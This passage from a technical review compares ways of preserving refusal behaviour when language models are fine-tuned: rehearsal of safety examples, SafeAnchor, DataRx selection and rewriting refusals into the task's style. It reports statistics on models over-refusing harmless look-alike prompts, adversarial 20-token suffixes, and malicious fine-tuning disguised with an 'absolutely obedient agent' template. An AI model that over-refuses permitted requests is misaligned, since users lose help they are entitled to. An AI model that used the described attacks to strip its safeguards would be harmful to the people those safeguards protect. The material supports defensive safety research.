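The score also doesn't penalize over-refusal. Guo and colleagues report good results on tests of general knowledge and conversation, so SafeAnchor doesn't seem to make models refuse everything. But neither test uses look-alike prompts, so the results can't show whether rehearsing less often avoids the over-refusal that ER caused.

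Guo and colleagues conclude from their comparison with uniform mixing that passive mixing is insufficient, but this comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the fault could lie in the examples rather than in mixing. The mixed-in examples came from BeaverTails, which nearly tripled harmful compliance when used for rehearsal in the DataRx experiments. SafeAnchor used BeaverTails too, but mostly to find the protected directions and to check that outputs stayed the same. Mixing trains directly on the dataset's responses in every round, so poor responses would harm mixing more than SafeAnchor. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead took 9.1% of their training examples from WildJailbreak, weighted them more heavily, and reduced harmful compliance to about 1% after three tasks.

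The two papers also report different effects of task order. In all six orders of Guo and colleagues' medical, legal and coding tasks, plain fine-tuning ended with a safety score between 40.5 and 44.9, a much narrower range than Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found for harmful compliance. The range may be narrower because Guo and colleagues averaged five runs per order, which removes some noise, or because their tasks had more similar effects. Their score could also hide an effect of order on refusals, since refusals make up only a third of it.

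SafeAnchor's clearest advantage is in the test with adversarial text, where Guo and colleagues report the refusal rate on its own. They searched for a 20-token string that made the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. After three tasks, the SafeAnchor model still refused 78.4% of these requests, compared with 49.3% after uniform mixing. The search ran for only 20 steps instead of the usual 500, so a longer search would probably succeed more often against both models.

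## Costs in task accuracy, refusals of harmless requests and computing

Rehearsal usually lowers a model's accuracy only slightly on the task it is learning, and it adds little computation. The larger drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests.

### Accuracy on the new task

In most experiments, safety examples change the task score by a few points at most. Zhang and colleagues made the widest set of comparisons in their DataRx experiments, training three models on seven tasks with one safety example for every hundred task examples. When they drew the safety examples at random from Aegis, the score was higher than without safety data in 9 of the 21 cases, lower in 9 and the same in 3. Some of the drops were tiny, such as the fall in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's code score from 56.7% to 55.5%, a difference of two problems on a test of 164.

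Mistral's score on mathematics may be an exception. It fell from 54.4% to 52.2%. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this drop alone could be due to chance. But Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral on mathematics with safety data 14 times, using two datasets and seven ways of choosing or rewriting the examples, and all 14 scores were below the score without safety data, by 2.2 points on average. They report only one run without safety data, however, and it may have scored high by chance. Of Llama's 14 scores on the same task, some were above its score without safety data and some were below.

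These scores all come from the task the model was fine-tuned on, so they would not reveal damage to other skills. Bianchi and colleagues tested other skills after adding 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions. LLaMA 7B's accuracy went from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA (physical common sense). Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by ChatGPT, went from 30.2% to 33.0%, which is within the margin of error.

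This is reassuring, but the three benchmarks are narrow. The usual software scores them by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so the model has no chance to refuse, and none of them requires a long chain of reasoning. Pham and colleagues also found that helpfulness was stable, but they measured it on a small set of instructions held out from Alpaca, the dataset that supplied their task data.

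*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that SafeLoRA, a different defence that corrects weight changes after training, made Llama models safer but consistently less accurate on four datasets with checkable answers. The paper also identifies models whose responses to safety questions have become incoherent. Studies of rehearsal would benefit from checking for incoherence too, because a damaged model can pass a safety test by writing nonsense.

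### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

The largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-sentence chain of thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before refusing. Reasoning accuracy in the table is an average over competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

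| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but reduced its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but also improved safety much less. Two other 32-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern on the science questions, although one of them was no safer with SafeChain.

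Huang and colleagues did safety training after reasoning training, on data that contained no reasoning problems, so nothing in the loss penalized the model for getting worse at them. They also updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. Rehearsal would mix the refusals with thousands of worked solutions, which would keep training the model to produce long chains of thought. The result shows that training on refusals can harm reasoning when the data contains no reasoning problems, but developers can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose if safety examples made up 5% or 10% of the data.

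*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. For rehearsal, a better baseline is the same model fine-tuned on the same task data without safety examples. Otherwise, the safety tax would include any loss of skill caused by the task data.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the accuracy loss comes from training on text that other models wrote. They have the model itself reword each chain of thought and response before training on them, and keep the original if the rewording runs too long or turns into commentary on the instructions. They tested this on s1.1-7B, whose reasoning accuracy started at 57.8%. Training on the original DirectRefusal text lowered it to 18.5%, while training on the reworded text lowered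 it only to 48.7%. The share of safe responses to harmful requests was 99.5% with the original text and 96.3% with the reworded text.

Rewording helped a lot with R1-ACT, where every chain of thought follows the same three steps, but much less with STAR-1, whose reasoning is more varied. Accuracy with STAR-1 rose from 40.7% to 44.1%. The damage may therefore come partly from the unfamiliar style and partly from repeating one pattern of thought hundreds of times, which rewording breaks up.

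Accuracy also fell with more safety data, from 56.6% to 16.4% as Xie and colleagues went from 100 to 600 examples of the original DirectRefusal text. A second experiment gave 29.0% for what seems to be the same 600-example condition, so single runs are evidently noisy.

Their most relevant result for rehearsal comes from a run with a form of LoRA and a lower learning rate. After training on the reworded examples, 98.7% of the model's responses to harmful requests were safe, and its reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training. It is unclear whether this result came from the rewording or from the change in training method. In the comparison run with the original text, the model's scores on all three tests of harmful requests were identical to those of the untrained model, so that training seems to have had no effect.

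### What a theorem says about the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive a limit on how much accuracy safety examples can cost. They study the same objective as uniform rehearsal, $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$. Let $L^*_{\text{task}}$ be the lowest task loss that any model could reach. Their theorem is

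$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - L^*_{\text{task}} \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both}} q(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts $x$ that can occur in both the safety data and the task data. Here $q(x)$ is the prompt's share of the safety data, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the safety data's answers to that prompt, $\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)$, differ from the task data's answers, $\mu_{\text{task}}(x)$.

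The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical one that gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safe answer to every other prompt. The hypothetical model is perfect on the task, and its only errors on the safety data are on the shared prompts. The trained model minimizes the combined loss, so its combined loss can't exceed the hypothetical model's. If it does worse on the task, it must offset the difference by doing better on the safety data, and it can offset at most $\lambda$ times the hypothetical model's errors there.

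Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05, 2% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the two answers to those prompts differ by 10 in the units of the loss. The task loss is then at most $0.05 \times 0.02 \times 10 = 0.01$ above its minimum. If no prompts overlap, as when the task data are mathematics problems and the safety prompts are requests for weapons, the bound is zero, so rehearsal does not raise the task loss.

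That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The model must be flexible enough to give the right answers to both kinds of prompt at once, and training must find the exact minimum. A real model has limited capacity, LoRA restricts it further, and training stops after a few passes, so learning refusals can disturb the answers to unrelated problems, an effect the theorem's assumptions rule out. The theorem also accounts only for prompts that occur in both datasets, not for prompts that are merely similar.

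The theorem gives only an upper limit on the drop in task performance, so it doesn't show that a trade-off is unavoidable, despite the paper's title. It would still hold if the drop were zero everywhere. The theorem is also consistent with the safety tax. Training on safety data alone is equivalent to making $\lambda$ infinitely large, and the bound then allows a drop of any size if even one prompt overlaps. If no prompts overlap, the theorem doesn't apply, because the objective no longer includes the task.

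Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions without refusals that stood in for alignment data, and then fine-tuning it on other datasets while rehearsing Orca. The task loss came closest to its minimum when the new task was editing code, which has little in common with Orca. The gap was larger with Alpaca, which resembles Orca. The experiments measured only training loss, not whether the models answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A model could match every task answer and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, because that question appears in neither dataset.

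### How researchers test for over-refusal

*XSTest* (2023) is the older and smaller of the two usual tests. Its authors wrote 250 harmless prompts that share words or themes with harmful ones, plus 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 of the harmless prompts from an early version, ten of each of five types:

- words with two meanings ("shoot a photo")
- figures of speech ("kill time")
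- harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden")
- real kinds of discrimination against absurd groups, such as black olives
- absurd kinds of discrimination against real groups, such as asking why gay people can't travel through time

OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger because language models wrote and filtered its prompts, which number about 80,000. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them into harmless requests that still sounded harmful, and a panel of other models removed any that remained harmful. The hard subset has roughly 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, so high refusal rates on it result partly from how Cui and colleagues chose the prompts. That helps explain why the original Llama model in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments refused 72.4% of the hard subset but only 4.8% of *XSTest*.

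A judge that detects refusals by looking for phrases like "I cannot" can miss some of them. When *XSTest* asked one variant of Llama 2 questions such as how to blow up a balloon, the model replied that the questions were "not meaningful". This judge would count that reply as an answer.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

*XSTest* attributes over-refusal to lexical overfitting, in which models react too strongly to particular words. Rehearsal can easily cause this. If "kill" appears in the training data only in requests paired with refusals, a model that refuses every prompt containing the word fits the data as well as one that refuses only harmful requests. Mathematics problems or film reviews do little to correct the mistake, because they rarely contain such words. A few refusal examples can protect a whole model because it generalizes broadly from them, but that generalization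 is likely to extend to some harmless requests too.

Training on more refusals makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues' model, trained on 22,000 examples including 2,000 safety examples, wrongly refused or hedged on more than half of the 50 *XSTest* prompts. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added random safety examples. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data in mathematics training and found that models that complied with fewer harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones.

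But the number of safety examples matters less than what they contain. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B, which originally refused none of the *XSTest* prompts, on just ten harmful requests from R1-ACT, and it then refused 56.2% of them. After training on the full R1-ACT set of 959 examples, which also teaches the model to recognize harmless requests, it refused only 18.8%. When trained on DirectRefusal instead, it refused 48.2% after ten examples and 50.2% after a thousand. A small buffer can therefore still cause over-refusal if every example in it is a refusal, at least when no task data accompany it.

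### Adding harmless prompts that look like attacks

The natural remedy is to include look-alike prompts with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got a modest improvement on OR-Bench by making them half of the buffer. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on a different kind of look-alike: harmless requests that use the role-play and hypothetical scenarios attackers use to get past refusals.

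Gupta and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 harmful requests written as attacks and collected 64 responses to each. Three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. For 2,388 requests, some but not all of the responses were harmful. The researchers then trained the model on half of these requests, either the half that most often produced harmful responses or a random half, using one of the model's own safe responses to each as the target. In two further runs, they alternated the same requests with an equal number of harmless prompts framed as attacks, using the model's own helpful answers as targets. WildGuardMix, like WildJailbreak, contains both harmful and harmless prompts framed as attacks. All results are percentages.

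| Training data | Harmful compliance (WildJailbreak) | Refusals of harmless "attacks" (WildJailbreak) | Refusals of harmless "attacks" (WildGuardMix) | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half plus harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
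| Random half plus harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Training on harmful requests alone made the model refuse 74% to 84% of the harmless prompts framed as attacks, and about a third of plain ones. The model had written the training responses itself, so unfamiliar phrasing can't explain the refusals. The shared feature was the form of the prompt more than any single word, which suggests that overfitting to vocabulary is only part of the problem. Adding the harmless prompts to the training data lowered refusals to between 30% and 51%, but harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in the run with the hardest requests.

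Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose a model receives 10,000 prompts framed as attacks, of which 100 are truly harmful. Based on the WildJailbreak figures for the hardest half, adding harmless examples would prevent about 3,400 mistaken refusals and allow three more harmful answers. A provider would probably accept this if its main worry were insults, but might not if it were biological weapons.

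The mixed runs had fewer refusals but more harmful compliance, so neither approach was better on both measures, although Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed runs as strictly better trade-offs. Training on the random half with harmless examples raised harmful compliance on WildGuardMix's harmful prompts to 4.4%, from 3.2% for the original model, and also increased refusals of harmless prompts.

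The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved less, with its refusals of harmless "attacks" falling from 90–94% to 52–72%. Neither model returned to its original rate. Gupta and colleagues also argue that ordinary harmless prompts would have helped less, because they don't resemble the requests that the model wrongly refuses. This is plausible, but they did not test this. They also used no task data. In rehearsal, safety examples are a small share of the total, so both the over-refusal and the benefit of the remedy could be smaller.

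### Computing and storage

Adding 500 safety examples to 5,000 task examples means 10% more examples in every pass. With batches of 128, a pass takes 43 updates instead of 40. The extra time may be more or less than 10%, because longer examples take longer to process. On eight H200 graphics processors, Huang and colleagues found that five passes over 1,000 SafeChain examples, which contain long chains of thought, took about 15 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the same number of short DirectRefusal examples. Memory use differed by less than 4% between the two.

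Drawing safety examples from a separate buffer at every step can take more computing than mixing them into the task data. Adding one safety example to each batch of five task examples increases the number of examples processed by 20%, and adding a safety batch as large as the task batch doubles it. Zhang and colleagues point out that rehearsal adds no computing when the trained model answers a request, unlike a separate moderation model or a step in which the model checks its own response.

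Storage matters only for logit matching. For 250 responses of 200 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and two bytes per logit, the stored scores take up

$$250 \times 200 \times 32{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 3.2 \text{ GB}$$

The token IDs of the same responses would fit in about 100 kilobytes. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so its logits would take about 12.8 GB. That is still easy to store on disk, but it can be awkward to hold in a graphics processor's memory during training. A developer using LoRA can avoid storing logits because the original weights stay frozen in memory. Temporarily switching off the update and running the model on the safety example gives the same logits, but takes extra computing. This stops working once the developer merges the update into the weights for another round of fine-tuning, unless they keep a copy of the original model.

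Choosing examples can take far more computing than training on them. To find its 2,388 usable requests, Gupta and colleagues' method generated 320,000 responses and had three judge models label each one, for a total of 960,000 judgements. Training then used 1,194 of the requests, once each. Uniform rehearsal doesn't need this generation or labelling, and whoever published the dataset did the work of building it.

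## Which safety examples work

A hundred safety examples can make a model much safer or much less safe, depending on where they come from. In the DataRx experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 20.24% of harmful requests on average after fine-tuning without safety examples. Adding one random example from Aegis for every hundred task examples lowered the rate to 7.50%, while adding the same number from BeaverTails raised it to 59.23%. Aegis also made the other two models safer, and BeaverTails made both less safe.

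These runs used a fairly high learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning did much less damage at a tenth of that rate, so a few bad examples might also do less harm at a lower rate.

### What the two datasets contain

Both datasets contain harmful answers as well as safe ones, so neither is a collection of refusals. They were built to train moderation classifiers and reward models, which need examples of both kinds.

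Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from provocative questions, mostly taken from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They had Alpaca-7B, an early model that often complied with harmful requests, answer each question several times. Crowdworkers then checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. In the larger version of the dataset, 44.64% of the labels are "safe".

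An answer can be labelled safe without being a refusal, because the crowdworkers judged whether the question and answer together posed a risk. In one example from their guidelines, a plain list of four-letter slang words is a safe answer to a question about such words. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that a classifier labelled only 19% of the harmless BeaverTails conversations unhelpful, a rough proxy for the share of refusals. That figure is uncertain, partly because the paper puts the harmless share of the dataset at 55%, not 45%.

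The labels are also noisy, with crowdworkers agreeing on them about 82% of the time. Ji and colleagues count 333,963 labelled pairs but only 99,734 distinct ones, averaging 3.34 annotations each, so every annotation seems to have its own row. If so, keeping every row labelled safe will also keep some pairs that most annotators considered unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues cite the second version of Aegis. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes this dataset of 34,248 samples, of which 17,368 include a response and the rest are prompts alone. Mistral-7B-v0.1 wrote most of the responses and often complied with harmful requests. To compensate, Ghosh and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemma-2-27B, to write 5,200 refusals. Some decline directly, while others explain the consequences or offer a different kind of help. These deliberate refusals make up at least 30% of the responses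 in the dataset.

At least three people labelled each Aegis conversation as a whole. A conversation could be labelled unsafe because of the request alone, even if the response was a refusal. A jury of three language models therefore judged the response separately in each conversation labelled unsafe.

### How a safety dataset can do harm

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they removed the unsafe examples from BeaverTails before sampling at random. If they did not, more than half of their "safety" examples would have been harmful answers. For a mathematics task with 7,168 examples, about 40 of the 72 safety examples would have been harmful, which would have poisoned the task data.

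Mixing in BeaverTails examples raised Llama 3's harmful compliance from 6.28% to 31.60%, even after Fang and colleagues removed every example with an unsafe label or an empty answer. Mislabelled pairs could account for some of this increase. The rest may come from correctly labelled pairs in which Alpaca answers a provocative question. If refusal depends mostly on a response's opening words, even a harmless answer can do damage by teaching the model to begin by answering the kind of question it would otherwise refuse.

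However, when Guo and colleagues mixed 10% BeaverTails data into each task as a baseline for SafeAnchor, the resulting model was safer than one trained with plain fine-tuning. It also refused more harmful requests that contained adversarial text, so the gain was not limited to truthfulness and bias.

The difference may lie in how Guo and colleagues prepared the data. They describe the mixed-in examples only as safety data, but another part of their method used 500 BeaverTails examples, which they describe as harmful prompts with correct refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. If they chose the mixed-in examples the same way, their baseline used a much better dataset than random sampling would give. Alternatively, plain fine-tuning may have left their model so unsafe that even poor examples helped. In the DataRx experiments, Mistral was also very unsafe after plain fine-tuning,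 yet random BeaverTails examples made it even less safe. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because Mistral was already unsafe before fine-tuning, whereas Guo and colleagues' model started out much safer.

Pham and colleagues tested the effect of preparation more directly. They took harmful BeaverTails prompts with unsafe answers and had GPT-4o mini replace the answers with refusals, which produced about 3,000 examples for around $0.70. At every sample size, harmful compliance was lower with these examples than with random pairs labelled safe. But the prompts also differed. Questions that drew unsafe answers from Alpaca are probably more harmful, on average, than those that drew safe answers, so rewriting the answers may not account for all of the improvement.

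*Representation Noising* (2024) describes a larger set of the same kind, with 18,106 examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote new responses to the unsafe questions, and a classifier checked that the responses were safe. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports results from using this set in Lisa, the defence that alternates between safety data and task data. As the share of training steps spent on the safety data rose from 10% to 90%, the harmfulness score fell from 1.52 to 1.01, apparently on a scale that starts at 1.

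The evidence therefore suggests that the main problem with BeaverTails is its answers, not its questions. Developers who use the dataset should replace the answers or select from them carefully, rather than rely on the safe label.

### Four kinds of safety example

Even a dataset written for safety training contains more than refusals of harmful requests. Pham and colleagues used WildGuard to sort the examples in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it.

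| Request | Response | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | A request for steps to steal from Starbucks, which the response declines |
| Harmful | Safe answer | A request to research religions with "intolerable" customs, which the response answers with cautions |
| Harmless | Refusal | A request to research robbery laws in Kentucky, which the response meets with a warning that robbery is illegal |
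| Harmless | Helpful answer | A request to demonstrate cooking, which the response accepts |

They then added 50 examples of one kind at a time to the Alpaca task data and repeated this with ten random draws. Of the four kinds, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same with all of them.

Pham and colleagues suggest that these refusals give the model a clear signal about when to decline, but they did not test this explanation. It is consistent with the importance of a response's opening words. Only a refusal of a harmful request trains the model to open with a refusal when it should. A safe answer to a harmful request trains it to engage with such requests, and a refusal of a harmless request trains it to decline when it shouldn't. A helpful answer to an ordinary request adds little because most of the 20,000 Alpaca examples are already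 of that kind.

This ranking covers harmfulness, not over-refusal. Helpful answers did little to reduce harmful compliance here, but in the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado and by Gupta and colleagues, helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones reduced mistaken refusals. A buffer of refusals alone is the best choice only if mistaken refusals don't matter much.

### Covering different kinds of harm

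A random sample may contain many refusals about theft and almost none about self-harm. To prevent this, Pham and colleagues had a language model label each example with one or more categories of harm, then drew equally from every category. In a second version, they drew only refusals of harmful requests. The table shows harmful compliance on the reworded SALAD-Bench requests.

| Safety examples | Random | Balanced categories | Balanced categories, refusals only |
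|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

With 150 examples, balancing the categories and limiting the sample to refusals lowered harmful compliance by 7 percentage points, and the confidence intervals with and without these rules do not overlap. With 250 examples the intervals overlap, and with 1,000 the gap is less than one point. With 100 examples, balancing the categories made little difference until Pham and colleagues also limited the sample to refusals.

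These gains are modest compared with the effect of adding more data. The results for 150 and 250 random examples suggest that about 200 random examples would do as well as 150 selected ones. Selection is therefore most useful when good safety examples are scarce, or when a developer wants to keep the buffer small to limit over-refusal.

The rules also helped aligned models, though not always by much. With 100 examples, the harmfulness score (on a 0-to-4 scale) fell from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 Instruct but only from 0.72 to 0.70 for Mistral.

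Pham and colleagues also tried choosing the most typical examples in each category. They represented each example's meaning as a vector, averaged the vectors in each category, and took the examples closest to the average. When limited to refusals, this method gave 21.2% harmful compliance with 150 examples and 15.2% with 350, compared with 10.5% for random choice at 350. They ran the method only once at each size, so some of the difference is probably noise. But typical examples also tend to resemble one another, which reduces the variety that balancing is meant to provide.

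### Requests the model still answers

Which refusals are useful may also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues gave each model harmful requests from Aegis and divided them into easy ones, which it already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They replaced every response with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two groups differed only in their requests. All three models complied less with harmful requests after fine-tuning with the hard requests than with the easy ones, on all three sets of test requests.

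One reason may be that training on a refusal changes the weights more when the model gives that refusal a low probability. Hard requests may also be subtler, and so teach the model more about which requests to refuse.

Easy requests can also help. The harmful requests in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer were all easy in this sense, and rehearsing written refusals to them almost eliminated Mistral's harmful compliance. But their buffer was a much larger share of the training data, and they gave it extra weight. With only one safety example per hundred task examples, it probably matters more that each one teaches the model something new.

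Hard requests show where the original model was weak, which is not necessarily where fine-tuning will weaken it. Some of their benefit may therefore come from fixing existing weaknesses rather than preventing forgetting. To separate these effects, researchers could compare hard requests with requests that the model refused before fine-tuning but answered afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

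### How DataRx scores an example

Sorting examples into easy and hard puts hesitant and firm refusals in the same group. DataRx replaces the two groups with a continuous score, which it calculates from the model's hidden states (the vectors inside each layer) in five steps.

1. Collect reference examples. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers, spread over 20 categories.
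2. Run the model on these examples and record the hidden state at the end of each response, in every layer. For layer $l$, average the refusals to get a center $C_r^l$ and the harmful answers to get a center $C_c^l$.
3. Measure how much any request and response $d$, with hidden state $h^l(d)$, resembles a refusal:

$$s^l(d) = \cos\big(h^l(d),\, C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d),\, C_c^l\big), \qquad R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l(d)$$

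4. For each candidate, which has a request $x$ and a reference response $y^{\text{safe}}$ from the dataset, have the model write its own response $y^{\text{own}}$. The candidate's score is the difference between the two:

$$\text{SAS}(x) = R(x, y^{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y^{\text{own}})$$

5. Rank the candidates by this score and keep the top $K$.

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and $L$ is the number of layers. Averaging over all layers avoids having to find the best layer for each model. The score is high when the dataset's response is a clear refusal and the model's own response is not. Three cases from the paper illustrate this.

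| Request | Dataset's response | Model's own response | $R$, dataset | $R$, model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defacing Mount Rushmore | Refusal | Engages with the question, with warnings | 0.140 | −0.100 | 0.240 |
| Robbing the Louvre | Refusal | Refusal | 0.148 | 0.172 | −0.024 |
| Slipping an insect into someone's food | A story about a friend who eats insects | Refusal | −0.108 | 0.164 | −0.271 |

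Under this score, the Louvre example is passed over because the model already refuses that request, and the insect example ranks near the bottom because the dataset's response is worse than the model's own.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the comparison with the model's own response adds. They selected 100 examples using either the full score or only $R$ for the dataset's response. The full score gave lower harmful compliance for every model and dataset. For Llama, the rate fell from 3.36% to 0.67% with Aegis and from 6.74% to 3.22% with BeaverTails. For Mistral with BeaverTails, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 45.36% to 40.22%. These runs had no randomly chosen examples for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from finding clear refusals.

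### Results with both datasets

The next table compares ways of choosing the same number of safety examples. "Balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' method of drawing the same number of refusals from each category. All figures are harmful compliance rates in per cent, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Selection | Llama, BeaverTails | Llama, Aegis | Qwen, BeaverTails | Qwen, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis |
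|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Random | 59.2 | 7.5 | 50.1 | 13.8 | 88.3 | 37.8 |
| Longest responses | 50.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| Balanced refusals | 27.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 71.7 | 32.9 |
| DataRx | 13.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 62.4 | 30.0 |

DataRx had the lowest average in every column, and it made BeaverTails, a harmful dataset, useful. Balanced refusals did not make it useful for Llama or Qwen, which surprisingly ended less safe than with no safety examples. WildGuard, which selected the refusals, may have misclassified some answers as refusals, or Alpaca's refusals may have been too weak to help.

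With Aegis, DataRx beat balanced refusals by only one to three points. These gaps are too small to be sure of, because Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the main comparison. Elsewhere, the paper gives different averages for what seem to be the same Llama runs with DataRx: 17.19% instead of 13.70% with BeaverTails, and 5.48% instead of 4.31% with Aegis. DataRx's advantage of 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails would remain even with a discrepancy of that size.

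The source of the examples mattered at least as much as the selection method. For Llama and Mistral, random examples from Aegis did better than examples that DataRx selected from BeaverTails, and for Qwen the two were nearly equal. A developer with a good set of refusals gains less from a sophisticated selection method than one with a poor dataset.

### Why the longest responses did so badly

Choosing the longest responses works well for general instruction training, but it worked very badly for safety examples. With Aegis, it raised Llama's harmful compliance to 53.7%, whereas random examples from the same dataset lowered it to 7.5%.

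Zhang and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a response's first few tokens, so extra length adds no safety signal. That would explain why long responses failed to help, but not why they did so much harm. A more likely reason is that refusals tend to be short and full answers long, so a rule that picks long responses selects answers, including harmful ones. If so, the pool for this test contained many responses that were not refusals. The examples that DataRx ranked highest were mostly fairly short, while some of the lowest-ranked were much longer.

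### What selection still requires

All these methods need a pool of candidates that already contains good examples. DataRx can find the better refusals in BeaverTails, but it can't improve them or supply missing kinds of examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes a failure to protect privacy that neither of two general safety datasets reliably prevented. Choosing more carefully from those datasets might not help if they contain few examples about privacy.

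DataRx also needs reference examples, including 100 harmful answers, and access to the model's hidden states. A company that fine-tunes its own model has that access, but a customer using a fine-tuning service does not. The model has to answer every candidate request before the ranking begins. For all of BeaverTails, that would be 16,851 responses, one for each distinct prompt.

The score does not require a judge model, but other parts of the process do. Zhang and colleagues limited DataRx's selection to harmful requests with refusals, and finding these in a large dataset requires a classifier such as WildGuard. Pham and colleagues need a classifier to identify refusals and a language model to label the kinds of harm. If the classifier mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones, the model will learn from the buffer to refuse them. Choosing hard requests could make this worse, because a model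 is especially likely to answer harmless requests, and mislabelled ones could therefore be chosen as hard.

DataRx scores each example separately, so it can select many similar ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety explains why adding more Aegis examples sometimes increased harmful compliance. Ranking candidates within each category of harm would be a simple way to combine their method with Pham and colleagues' balancing, but neither group tested this.

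## Whether each task needs its own safety dataset

Rehearsal would be much less practical if every new task needed its own carefully built safety dataset. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this kind of objection in *AsFT*, saying that defences that rely on data need high-quality datasets, which are costly and prone to bias.

A general set of refusals could fail on a new task for three reasons. Its prompts may look so different from the task's that the model treats them as a separate kind of input. The task may bring hazards that the set leaves out, such as bad advice about medicines. Or the customer may need the model to refuse different things. A language model can address the first problem in minutes by reformatting old examples, but the second needs someone who knows the field to decide, for example, what a safe answer about drug doses looks like.

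### Rewriting safety examples in the style of the task

*Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difference in format by having another language model, GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2 13B, rewrite refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. This model receives four of the customer's examples, then one safety request and its response. It writes a new prompt and answer that match the customer's phrasing but keep the content of the safe response.

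They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven datasets with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. When they used each dataset's usual prompt format, the model still complied with none of the harmful requests in their main test, so there was no damage for safety examples to prevent. This result depends on the training settings, since Zhang and colleagues found clear damage on similar tasks with a learning rate ten times as high.

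Eiras and colleagues designed their method to defend against a malicious customer who disguises an attack as ordinary task data. One disguise they tried was a version of the "absolutely obedient agent" template, and the other turned each question into an instruction with a full-sentence answer. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any dataset. The table shows harmful compliance when safety examples made up half of the training data.

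| Task data | Disguise | No safety examples | Original safety examples | Rewritten safety examples |
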